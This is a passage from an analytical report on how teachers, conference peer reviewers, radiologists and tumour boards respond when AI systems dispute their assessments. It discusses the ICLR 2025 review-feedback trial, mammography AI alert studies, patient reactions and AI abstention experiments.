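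The theory also may not carry over from politics to professional work. A voter's mistaken belief about gun control has almost no consequences for the voter, while a radiologist who misses a fracture may harm a patient and face a complaint. Most professional assessments also don't signal membership of a group. A teacher doesn't lose her colleagues' respect for thinking that one paragraph on Egypt is "developed". The theory fits better when an objection concerns a belief that does signal membership, such as a referee's commitment to one side of a long dispute over methods, or a staffroom's shared conviction that machines can't mark essays.

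In a 2016 study, Kahan and colleagues gave judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public problems about how to interpret a law, with details chosen to appeal to people with particular political outlooks. Members of the public tended to divide along political lines, but judges with opposing outlooks mostly agreed on the answer. The same judges divided much as the public did when they rated the risks of climate change or legalising marijuana. Professional training seemed to protect them from political bias, but only in their own kind of work.

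The judges' result is encouraging for reviewers whose politics might influence their assessments. But it doesn't show how reviewers respond when their professional identity is threatened, because nobody told the judges that a machine had interpreted the law better than they had.

### Self-affirmation as a remedy

If reviewers reject objections because they feel threatened, it might help to make them feel more secure first. In his 1988 self-affirmation theory, Claude Steele argued that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and don't need to defend every part of that picture if the rest is secure. In a typical self-affirmation exercise, someone picks a value that matters to her, such as friendship or religion, and writes for a few minutes about why it matters. The value is normally unrelated to the threat, so a teacher about to read objections to her marking would write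 about her family rather than her record.

Early results were promising. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Steele reported in 2000 that people who had done such an exercise were more open to evidence against their views on capital punishment. In 2004, Joshua Correll, Steven Spencer and Mark Zanna found that affirmed participants were better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. This skill would be especially useful in a dispute, since a reviewer who only becomes more agreeable will accept the AI's mistakes as well as its corrections.

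Later results have been weaker. In 2015, Tracy Epton and colleagues pooled experiments on health messages and found that affirmation increased acceptance of the message by about 0.17 standard deviations. This means the average affirmed person is more accepting than about 57% of people who didn't do the exercise, compared with 50% if the exercise had no effect. In 2022, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues published studies by separate research teams on political attitudes, factual beliefs and conspiracy theories. The teams used different exercises and measures, and consistently found little effect.

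Research in schools has had a similar history. Affirmation writing exercises had appeared to raise the grades of pupils from minority groups in one American school district. In 2017, Paul Hanselman and colleagues reported that they had repeated the experiment there with the same procedures and found no benefit. None of the proposed explanations for when affirmation works could account for the difference.

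None of the experiments with doctors, cadets or security professionals described here included an affirmation exercise. The results from health and politics give little reason to make teachers write about their families before they read an AI's notes. Even if the theory is right, the exercise can help only reviewers who feel threatened. It would not help a teacher who rejects the AI's objections because they are usually wrong, or one who is calmly overconfident and needs to see her error rate.

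A school could test the idea cheaply by asking half its teachers to write about a personal value and the other half to write about something neutral, such as their journey to work. All of them would then read the same AI objections to marks they had already given. Some of the objections would need to be wrong, and the teachers would have to say how confident they were in each mark before reading them. If affirmation reduces defensiveness, the first group should accept more of the sound objections but no more of the wrong ones, and the difference between the groups should be greatest among teachers who find the AI's objections threatening.

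## A field trial: AI feedback to peer reviewers

In the autumn of 2024, the organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, ran a randomised trial in which thousands of reviewers received comments from an AI system on their finished reviews. Unlike the participants in most experiments on AI advice, these reviewers were experts doing their usual work, and their reviews affected whether papers were accepted.

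About four referees read each ICLR paper. Each writes a summary, lists strengths, weaknesses and questions, and gives several scores, including an overall rating and their confidence in it. The authors then reply in writing, and referees can change their scores before the conference decides which papers to accept. Submissions for 2025 rose by 61% to more than 11,000, and authors at such conferences often complain of short, vague reviews. In response, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the Review Feedback Agent, which they describe in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025).

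### How the tool worked

The tool looked for three faults in a review. These examples are paraphrased from the instructions that Thakkar and colleagues wrote for it.

| Fault | Referee's comment | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | The writing needs polishing | Which sections are difficult to follow? |
| Misunderstanding | The paper has no efficiency results for Transformer models | Does Figure 5 answer your question? (with a quotation from the paper) |
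| Unprofessional remarks | The authors don't care about the effects of their research | Please revise remarks about the authors' personalities or intentions |

A referee who is asked for more detail can name the difficult sections and still think the paper is badly written, so the request doesn't contradict her. Feedback that she misunderstood something contradicts her directly, and she can check it by looking at the figure. Feedback about tone is closest to a value dispute, since it concerns how referees should treat authors.

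The process began an hour after a referee submitted her review, which gave her time to correct small mistakes. The tool then processed the review and the paper's text using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, in five roles. Two "actors" separately drafted feedback on individual comments in the review. An "aggregator" merged their lists and removed duplicates. A "critic" checked the quotations and factual claims against the paper and deleted trivial suggestions, and a "formatter" paired each remaining suggestion with the comment it addressed.

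The feedback then had to pass four automated reliability tests. It had to address the referee and not the authors, do more than praise her, add something to what she had written, and have the right format. If it failed, the tool started again, and after a second failure the referee received no feedback. None of the tests checked whether the feedback was true, so its accuracy depended on the earlier steps, especially the critic's. Each review took about a minute to process and cost around 50 cents, and the whole trial cost roughly $11,000.

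Only the referee and the conference's programme chairs could see the feedback. The referee knew that a language model had written it and was free to ignore it. Thakkar, in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, announced beforehand that the feedback would not affect acceptance decisions and that there would be no further exchange with the system. A referee who thought a suggestion was wrong therefore couldn't argue with it, but she also had no one to please by accepting it, except perhaps the programme chairs.

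### What the referees did

Before reviewing began, Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would be eligible for feedback. In total, 22,467 reviews were selected for feedback and 22,364 served as controls. Reviewers received feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews. The tool found nothing worth changing in another 2,692, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed the reliability tests.

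Referees updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the control group, not counting trivial edits such as corrected typos. This comparison may slightly overstate the tool's effect, because the control group includes reviews that were already good enough to need no feedback. But even if nobody had updated any of the 3,521 selected reviews without feedback, the update rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, still 13 percentage points above the control group. The feedback clearly prompted referees to edit, but if they would otherwise have edited at the control group's rate, about a third of the updates would have happened anyway.

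To find out whether the updates followed the suggestions, Thakkar and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each review before and after the feedback. It classified 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions as adopted, or 17.5% (the paper gives 17.7%). Referees who updated their reviews adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions they received. The model's labels mostly matched those that people had assigned by hand to 222 suggestions. But referees may have made some of these changes without prompting, and the control group can't be used to estimate how many, because nobody generated suggestions for its reviews.

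The 17.5% is also not a switch rate, because a referee who didn't adopt a suggestion may have read and rejected it, meant to come back to it, or never opened the message. Most reviews arrived in the last few days before the deadline, when referees had less time to revise, and those who had submitted early updated more often.

The remaining results compare what happened to the two groups afterwards.

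| | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the review | 7 words | 21 words |
| Referees who changed a score before the rebuttal | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Average length of the authors' rebuttal | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the referee's replies | 110 words | 116 words |
| Referees who changed a score during the rebuttal | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

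Slightly more referees in the feedback group changed a score before the rebuttal, about one extra referee in every 170, but average scores changed no more than in the control group. Acceptance rates also didn't differ significantly between papers with at least one review selected for feedback and papers with none. The result is compatible with anything from a slight fall in acceptances to a rise of about three percentage points.

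The tool had no access to the referees' scores and was instructed to ignore comments about ratings, so its feedback didn't ask for score changes. A referee could adopt every suggestion and still think the paper deserved the same score. The steady scores therefore aren't evidence that referees resisted the feedback.

The updated reviews seem to have been clearer. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and updated reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues chose these pairs from reviews whose reviewers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe updated reviews in general. The comparison also measured only preference, and a clearer, more specific criticism can still be wrong.

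Before the rebuttal, referees who updated their reviews were more likely than other recipients of the feedback to raise their confidence score and lower the paper's soundness score. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that revising made them surer of their assessments. A referee who has to explain why an assumption is a problem may convince herself that it is a serious one. But the referees who chose to update differed from those who didn't, and may have been changing their minds already. The feedback may also have made some referees harder to persuade, though those who updated raised their scores for the papers by more than the others did during the rebuttal.

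The trial has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Liora's *Can AI Fix Peer Review?*, which gives the same 27% update rate as the 2025 preprint. PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser*, a Swiss news report, repeats that figure and the 12,000 adopted suggestions, but says updated reviews were 80 words longer than those of the control group. In the preprint, the updated reviews were 80 words longer than their own first versions.

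### Few of the suggestions were disputes

Nearly half of the suggestions were for referees to clarify a concern about a paper's methods. Most of the others were similar, such as to name a baseline for comparison or explain more fully what was wrong with a diagram. The tool rarely told referees that they had misunderstood the paper. Thakkar and colleagues wanted to avoid false accusations, so they instructed it to do this only when it was certain of the error and could quote the passage that proved it.

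This caution probably protected the tool's reputation, but as a result the trial provides little evidence about how experts respond to contradiction. A referee who adds two sentences to a criticism hasn't conceded that it was mistaken, and she may have stated her original view more forcefully.

Thakkar and colleagues used a language model to sort the suggestions into five topics. Referees adopted between 14% and 18% of the suggestions in each topic, with no statistically significant differences. The similar rates are not evidence that people accept factual and judgemental objections equally, because the topics were subjects such as methods, proofs and diagrams, and a suggestion about any of these can involve either a fact or a judgement.

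The paper doesn't report how often referees adopted each type of suggestion, though this more useful breakdown should be possible. When the model judged whether referees had adopted a suggestion, it also labelled the suggestion as concerning vagueness, a misunderstanding or unprofessional language. Even a few suggestions about misunderstandings would be valuable if researchers read the updated reviews and recorded whether each referee withdrew, reworded or replaced the disputed claim.

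One of the paper's examples shows why interpreting the adoption count requires reading the reviews. A referee had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The feedback pointed to a table with results for Llama 2 and asked whether it answered the question. The referee then changed the question to ask about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. Thakkar and colleagues present this as an adopted suggestion, and the new question is more precise. But the adoption count can't show whether she had Llama 3 in mind from the start or, as cognitive dissonance theory would predict, looked for another gap in the paper after learning that the first one didn't exist.

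The trial also had no group that received the same suggestions from a person, so it can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of being asked.

### What referees said about the feedback

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 ICLR referees and interviewed nine of them for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, presented at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. On average, the referees rated the feedback's relevance slightly above neutral, at 4.5 on a seven-point scale, and were slightly willing to use such a tool again. Their ratings of how useful and constructive it was did not differ significantly from neutral. The study found no sign that the feedback made them feel less responsible for their reviews.

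Chen and colleagues report that 78.4% of the referees intended to revise their reviews and 56.9% did so, which they interpret as a gap between intention and action. One referee did admit that laziness might have stopped him. But the survey item for intention was "I considered revising my review after receiving feedback", and a referee who considered revising may never have intended to. Deciding against a change may be the ideal response to an objection, as long as the reviewer considers the objection properly.

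Nineteen of the referees who revised their reviews said what they had changed. Most had added explanations or examples, improved their wording or made their requests to authors more concrete. One said he had changed some wording but none of his decisions. This matches the trial, in which reviews got longer but average scores barely changed.

The most common complaint in the interviews was that the feedback was generic. Referees compared it to a checklist of advice, such as adding references or giving more detail, that wasn't specific to the paper. One said, "If you're going to tell me 'to be more detailed,' then tell me how." Several had read a few suggestions, found them shallow and ignored the rest, so minor suggestions can lead reviewers to miss important ones that come later.

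Others disliked being second-guessed. One doctoral student compared the AI to a critic and said he wouldn't go back to a review once he had finished writing it. That kind of commitment makes late objections less effective. He had asked some authors for another experiment and explained why they needed it, and the AI had told him to ask why they hadn't done it already. He also thought senior referees would resent such advice because they were already experts. That would be an identity threat, but he had been reviewing for only six months and was guessing at how other people felt.

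More experienced referees revised less often, with a correlation of −0.30. Chen and colleagues suggest that experienced referees were more confident in their first judgements. They may also have written better reviews, which left less to improve. The correlation is uncertain, though. The researchers compared about six background characteristics with both intention and revision, and only this result was significant (p = 0.037). If none of the characteristics had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one of twelve p-values falling below the usual 0.05 threshold would still be nearly half.

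The sample was also small and unusual. Chen and colleagues recruited people through mailing lists, social media and flyers at the conference, and paid each a £5 voucher. Of the 51 participants, 45 were men and only five were at doctoral level or beyond. Referees had to have used the feedback tool to take part, which would have excluded many who ignored it. This probably helps explain why the survey's revision rate was more than twice the trial's 26.6%. The researchers relied on referees' own accounts and couldn't compare them with the reviews. Still, the interviews suggest some reasons why the other 73% in the trial didn't revise their reviews, which the trial's figures can't show.

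One reason is that the tool didn't offer the help some of these referees wanted. They agreed that the suggestions had improved their reviews but didn't find the tool useful, because they saw their job as judging a paper's novelty and rigour, and it had helped them only with expression. Several wanted an AI that could find related work or check facts. One proposed that it should check referees' claims on behalf of the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviews. Such checks would produce many more real disputes than the ICLR tool did.

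### Later experiments

Conferences have since tried other uses of AI in reviewing, but the following experiments don't test how referees respond when an AI tells them their claims are wrong.

| Conference | What it tested |
|---|---|
| AAAI-26 | AI reviews of the submitted papers |
| ICML 2026 | Different rules on referees' own use of AI |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Reviewing without AI, with open-ended AI help, or with structured AI help |
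| EMNLP 2026 | AI reviews shown only to authors, after the rebuttal |

At AAAI, an AI review could contradict a human one by praising what the referee had criticised. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents to the organisers' survey preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. These ratings don't show whether any referee changed an assessment because of an AI review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) covers the ICML experiment, and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes those at NeurIPS and EMNLP. In the NeurIPS experiment, referees can consult the AI while they are still reviewing, so many will have no finished assessment for it to dispute.

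*PremiseCheck* (2026) comes closer to testing factual disputes, though it is a simulation and its flags are meant for area chairs. The system looks for criticisms that rest on a false statement about the paper under review. In one example, a referee complained that a paper didn't summarise its takeaways, and the authors replied that every experiment section ended with a summary. The system had given the referee's claim a 4% probability of being true.

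The simulation used reviews of papers on language technology, in which 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. Among the 5% of comments that the system rated most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random selection, so only about 10 to 14 of every 100 flagged comments would contain one. In the simulation, an area chair who glanced at three flags per paper and dismissed the bad ones would find an error in 40% of the papers that had one. If the same flags went straight to referees as objections, most would be false alarms, and referees would soon have good reason to stop reading them.

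Newer models may do better than the one ICLR used, but they still misread papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, made more incorrect criticisms than each paper's top-rated human referee, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. The AI reviewers often erred because they lost track of material in long papers and their supplements. Such an AI could easily tell a referee that a paper lacks an analysis she has seen in its appendix.

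The stakes for referees have risen too. *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews* warns that very poor reviews containing false claims breach the conference's code of ethics, and that the conference may reject the referee's own submissions as a penalty. Area chairs look for such reviews with help from software that detects AI-written text. Under these rules, a referee who received a private note about a false claim would have a strong reason to correct it, and perhaps also to withdraw a sound criticism that she couldn't easily defend. A trial would need to include some mistaken AI objections to tell these two effects apart.

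## Second readings in medicine

Medicine offers better field evidence than the ICLR trial, which could not measure how many of the suggestions referees should have adopted, only how many they did. In cancer screening, a radiologist records her reading of a scan, the software logs whether its reading differs, and a biopsy may later show whether the patient had cancer.

A woman has a biopsy only if somebody still finds her scan suspicious, so if a radiologist dismisses a cancer that the AI pointed out, nobody may know until she develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* counted a case as negative if doctors recommended no further tests, so any objection they dismissed was automatically counted as a false alarm. Longer follow-up helps with this problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast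 cancer screening* ran Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The system detected 25% of the interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after a scan that led to no diagnosis. The system would have been right to object in those cases, but the study can't show whether the radiologists would have accepted its objections.

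### Alerts in German breast screening

In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study that followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use viewing software with an AI system from Vara, a Berlin company whose staff co-wrote the paper. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used the software.

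The software included a "safety net". The radiologist first read the scan without the AI's marks. If she called it normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed her the suspicious region, and she had to accept or reject it.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist rejected the alert | 1,156 |
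| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancer found after an accepted alert | 204 |

The radiologists deferred to the AI in 48% of these disputes, compared with 5% for the veterinary radiologists who had already recorded a diagnosis. One likely reason is that the alerts were rare, appearing in fewer than 1% of examinations, and the company had set the threshold to avoid false alarms. Accepting an alert also committed the radiologist to little, because it only sent the scan to the conference, and only half of the accepted alerts led to a recall. The radiologists do seem to have looked again. Their median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net scans and 30 seconds for scans on which the AI gave no verdict, though the safety-net scans may also have been harder to read.

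The second reader of each scan might have caught some of the 204 cancers that Eisemann and colleagues write would otherwise have been missed. Still, the safety net could account for most of the gain in detection from using the AI. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, and the researchers estimated that using the AI raised detection by 1.0 per 1,000, from 5.7 to 6.7, without raising the recall rate. That estimate is uncertain, and radiologists were not randomly assigned to use the AI.

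Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejections were right. If cancer was as common among the rejected alerts as among the accepted ones, the rejected alerts would include about 220 cancers. The actual number should be lower if the radiologists could tell good alerts from bad ones, and the second reader may have caught some of those cancers anyway. The researchers plan to check after two to three years of follow-up.

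Even when a biopsy shows that the AI was right about a cancer, finding it may not benefit the woman. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm.

The 48% may not apply to every radiologist in the programme. The worklist showed which scans the AI had tagged as normal, and some radiologists read those in the AI software before switching to their usual software for the rest. They switched for practical reasons, such as a better zoom function, but doing so also let them avoid any alerts. First readings weren't fully independent, because a radiologist who saw no "normal" tag knew that the AI had not cleared the scan.

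### When only the AI objects

In PRAIM, the radiologist who had called the scan normal decided whether to accept the AI's objection, while in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial a panel decided. Two radiologists and an AI each read mammograms from 54,991 women, and any scan that at least one of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, compares the outcomes of these discussions.

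| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

The panels were three times as likely to recall a woman when only a radiologist had flagged her scan as when only the AI had. Yet the AI-initiated recalls found cancer more than six times as often as the radiologist-initiated ones. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of the AI-initiated recalls found invasive cancer, compared with 3% of the radiologist-initiated ones, so the difference was not only due to early, non-invasive cancers.

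This could reflect bias against the AI, but the yield would also be high if the panels had picked out the few AI flags that looked worst. If they had recalled women after AI-only flags at the same 14.2% rate, they would have recalled 181 more women and needed to find about six more cancers among them to match the yield from a lone radiologist's flags. The trial can't show whether those cancers existed, because the panels did not recall these women.

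The third row is stronger evidence that the panels could have made more use of the AI. When both radiologists flagged a scan and the AI didn't, the panels recalled more than half of the women, but only one in 40 of the women recalled had cancer. The lack of an AI flag was a good sign that a scan was clear. But these recalls also found nine cancers that the AI had missed.

### How likely an objection has to be

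Most of the AI's lone objections in Sweden were probably wrong, since only 1% of them led to a cancer diagnosis. Laboratory studies can make AI look much more accurate. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The AI was right in 55% of its disputes with consultants, 63% with senior residents and 67% with junior residents, so less experienced readers had more reason to defer to it. It isn't clear whether these figures come from readings made before or after the radiologists saw the AI's answers.

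When the AI flagged cancer and a consultant didn't, the AI was right in 157 of 236 readings, or two-thirds. It correctly disagreed with consultants on 15.7% of their readings of cancers and wrongly disagreed on 7.9% of their readings of healthy breasts. But cancer is far rarer in screening than in this sample. At these rates, if 6 women in 1,000 had cancer, 100,000 readings would produce about 94 correct disagreements and 7,850 false ones. The AI would be right in about 1.2% of them, close to the Swedish figure.

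A reviewer who wanted only to be right as often as possible would ignore objections like these. That rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and in screening a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary recall. The radiologist should accept an objection if the chance that it is right exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed cancer)

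If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a scan is worth following up when the chance of cancer is above 1/21, or about 5%. At least 9% of the alerts shown in PRAIM concerned a woman with cancer, so a radiologist could sensibly accept a typical alert while believing it was probably wrong. A Swedish panel could sensibly dismiss a typical AI-only flag, unless the scan looked more suspicious than most on a second look.

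Two radiologists could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to overrule the AI, because how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm is a value judgement. In PRAIM's AI group, conferences recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. On average, those recalls were just about worthwhile if a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 20 times as bad.

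### Residents who reread their own scans

Screening records show whether a radiologist accepted an objection, but not why. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiology residents in Craiova, Romania, for their reasons. The residents, who had 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging, rated 223 breasts on the BI-RADS scale, which in this study ran from 1 (normal) to 5 (very likely cancer). Four weeks later they rated the same breasts again with an AI's findings on the screen. Unlike the ear doctors, who may have forgotten their first diagnoses, the residents could see their original category and how confident they had been.

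The reviewers changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%) and changed only their confidence in another 325. Each time, they chose a reason from a short list.

| Reason | Changed the category | Changed only their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 79 (36.6%) | 18 (5.5%) |
| Trusted the AI over their first judgement | 70 (32.4%) | 271 (83.4%) |
| Other or unclear | 67 (31.0%) | 36 (11.1%) |

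Residents in the first row had seen something on the scan that they could assess for themselves, while those in the second row were relying on the AI's reputation. But residents may have trouble remembering which of these they did, and they may prefer to say that they overlooked something rather than that they deferred to software.

The changes did little for overall accuracy. Of the 216 new categories, 131 were closer to the one chosen by two experts and 80 were further away. Exact agreement with the experts rose from 46.6% to 47.6%, which could easily be chance. These overall figures don't show a larger improvement at an especially important boundary on the scale, between categories 3 and 4, where doctors start to consider a biopsy. Among breasts that the experts placed in category 4 or 5, the share that residents also placed there rose from 72% to 82%, with no increase in false alarms.

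Confidence rose more clearly than agreement did. Residents became more confident in 372 readings and less confident in 57, and the share of readings they rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence rose from 70% to 81%. This does not necessarily mean their readings improved, since some pathologists became more confident when an AI shared their error. No group reread the scans without the AI, so some of the rise may have come from looking at them twice.

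The residents sometimes had good reason to ignore the AI, because it analysed only two-dimensional images, while they also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. The experts' categories aren't proof of disease, so a resident whose assessment moved away from them may occasionally have been right.

### When the dispute is about treatment

A tumour board is a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. *Stage II colon cancer does ChatGPT recommend more intensive adjuvant therapy* (Birsin et al., 2025) compared a board's recommendations for 179 patients with ChatGPT-5's. The options after surgery were observation, a single type of chemotherapy drug, or a stronger combination that included oxaliplatin. The board and the AI agreed in 70.4% of cases. In most of the other 53, the AI recommended more treatment than the board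 did.

*AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in tumour boards by Liu, Wang and He (2026), describes a board that looked at the disputed cases again with the AI's advice visible and changed its recommendation in about half of them. That is similar to the acceptance rate for PRAIM's alerts, but it is much harder to say whether the board was right to change.

A biopsy can show whether a spot on a mammogram is cancer, but no test can show whether a particular patient should have had chemotherapy. If she has it and stays well, surgery alone might have cured her, and if she goes without it and the cancer returns, chemotherapy might not have prevented that. Researchers can compare large groups to learn which treatment works better on average, but the best choice for one patient also depends on her age, her other illnesses and how much she minds the side effects. The tumor board may know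 these things when the AI doesn't.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with a board doesn't prove the AI right. Yet they suggest that the AI may have identified undertreated patients, citing in part the board's change of mind after it saw the AI's advice. That reasoning is circular, since the board may have deferred to the AI.

They also say that most of the changes moved patients from observation to chemotherapy, which is hard to reconcile with the numbers. The board and the AI agreed on whether to give any chemotherapy in 91.1% of cases, so the two differed on this for only 16 patients. If the board changed about 26 recommendations, and most were of this kind, it must have deferred to the AI for at least 14 of those 16. This is possible, but it would mean that the board nearly always deferred on whether to give chemotherapy and seldom on which drugs to use.

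Changing its decision may also have had few consequences for the board. The study was retrospective and the patients had their operations between 2019 and 2024, so many had probably already been treated. The board could also infer from a case being brought back that something was wrong with the first decision. A fairer test would bring back some cases without the AI's advice, and some with advice to treat less.

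Researchers often have to settle treatment disputes with a further opinion because there is no biopsy result to check against. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a study in which an AI partly agreed with tumour boards on 33% of questions. Assessors preferred the AI's advice on 19.8% of questions and the board's on 13.2%. These figures add up to 33%, so assessors apparently preferred the AI's advice in 60% of the partial disagreements. This result reflects only the assessors' preferences, and other specialists might have chosen differently.

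### What patients think of a doctor who overrules the AI

A clinician who rejects an AI's objection may have to justify that decision to the patient. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having been screened for lung cancer. Each read one of four versions of the results. The lower reading was a 7 mm nodule with a 1–2% risk of cancer and advice to repeat the scan in six months. The higher reading was a 9 mm nodule with a 5–15% risk and advice to have another scan immediately.

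| Version | Would follow the radiologist's advice | Rating of the radiologist (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone, lower reading | 63.0% | 7.45 |
| Radiologist and AI agree, lower reading | 63.3% | 7.55 |
| Radiologist gives the higher reading, AI the lower | 64.5% | 7.58 |
| Radiologist gives the lower reading, AI the higher | 47.9% | 6.82 |

Participants rated the radiologist lower only when she saw less than the AI did. Even those who generally preferred to avoid medical treatment were not significantly more inclined to agree with her than neutral participants were. This reaction is partly reasonable, because a patient who learns that a competent system puts her risk at 5–15% has a reason to want the second scan, whatever she thinks of her doctor. The lower rating is harder to justify, because participants could not know which reading was correct.

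In *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 135 people had an online stress-management session. At the end, the doctor offered to consult an AI assistant, which either supported or disputed the doctor's recommendation. Disagreement made the medical advice seem more uncertain to participants, which lowered their trust in the doctor. Agreement made the recommendation seem more credible but the doctor lazier. Penn State's press account, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, links perceived laziness to disagreement instead, but the paper's abstract is the better source.

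A chatbot played the doctor in this experiment, and a session about everyday stress carries much less risk than a possible cancer. The lung-scan participants were only imagining their results. Real patients who know their doctor might be more forgiving or more alarmed.

Doctors who expect patients to react as the lung-scan participants did have a reason to accept the AI's objections when these call for more testing, even if they think the AI is wrong. This reason doesn't apply to objections that call for less testing. A mistaken rejection could also look worse if the hospital has a record of the AI's alert. Neither experiment measured doctors' decisions, so we don't yet know whether radiologists reject fewer alerts when they know patients will see them.

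## How to state a dispute and decide who settles it

A school, hospital or journal that uses an AI to check its reviewers must decide when the AI should object, what its note should contain, how much work the note should create for the reviewer, and who has the final say. Researchers have tested parts of each choice, but mostly on members of the public.

### Whether to object at all

An AI could send the teacher a note about every mark it would have given differently. Many would concern one borderline mark on a paragraph, and she would have to read them all. The AI could instead abstain, which means giving no advice on some items.

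In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 Americans eight financial decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. One group received advice on all eight decisions. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. This group saw only "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the middle four. On the last two decisions, the AI disputed everyone's choice and recommended a good option.

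| Accepted the AI's advice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made self-rated experts more receptive. Everyone else became slightly less receptive, which could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions probably isn't. Reactions depended on how skilled people thought they were, and the accuracy of their first answers had no detectable effect.

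The AI's abstentions seem to have prevented a decline in acceptance of its advice. When self-rated experts had chosen a bad option and the AI always advised, their acceptance fell from 56.7% early in the session to 41.4% later. With an AI that sometimes abstained, it rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues think that weighing one recommendation after another wears confident people out. These participants reported less mental effort when the AI abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 points of the 15-point increase in acceptance.

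Wolczynski and colleagues found no support for the idea that annoyance at being contradicted explains the decline in accepting advice. Over the first six decisions, people who always received advice did face more disagreements, about three on average compared with one for those whose AI sometimes abstained. But among the 55 self-rated experts who always received advice, those who had faced more disagreements were no less likely to accept advice later, and the decline was, if anything, larger among those who had faced fewer.

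This test is weak, however, because it included so few people that the result is compatible with each extra disagreement cutting the odds of acceptance by about 40% or raising them by about 65%. People who chose more bad options also faced more disagreements, and they had better reason to accept advice. The main comparison can't settle the question either, because on the two decisions where one AI gave no message, the other recommended a different option. People with the silent AI therefore received fewer messages and also faced fewer disagreements.

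The researchers made the AI abstain at random, so its remaining advice was no better than before. A school would do better to have the AI withhold its weakest objections. It should also tell teachers what the AI's silence means, because they can't treat it as agreement if the AI is also silent when unsure.

### What the note should contain

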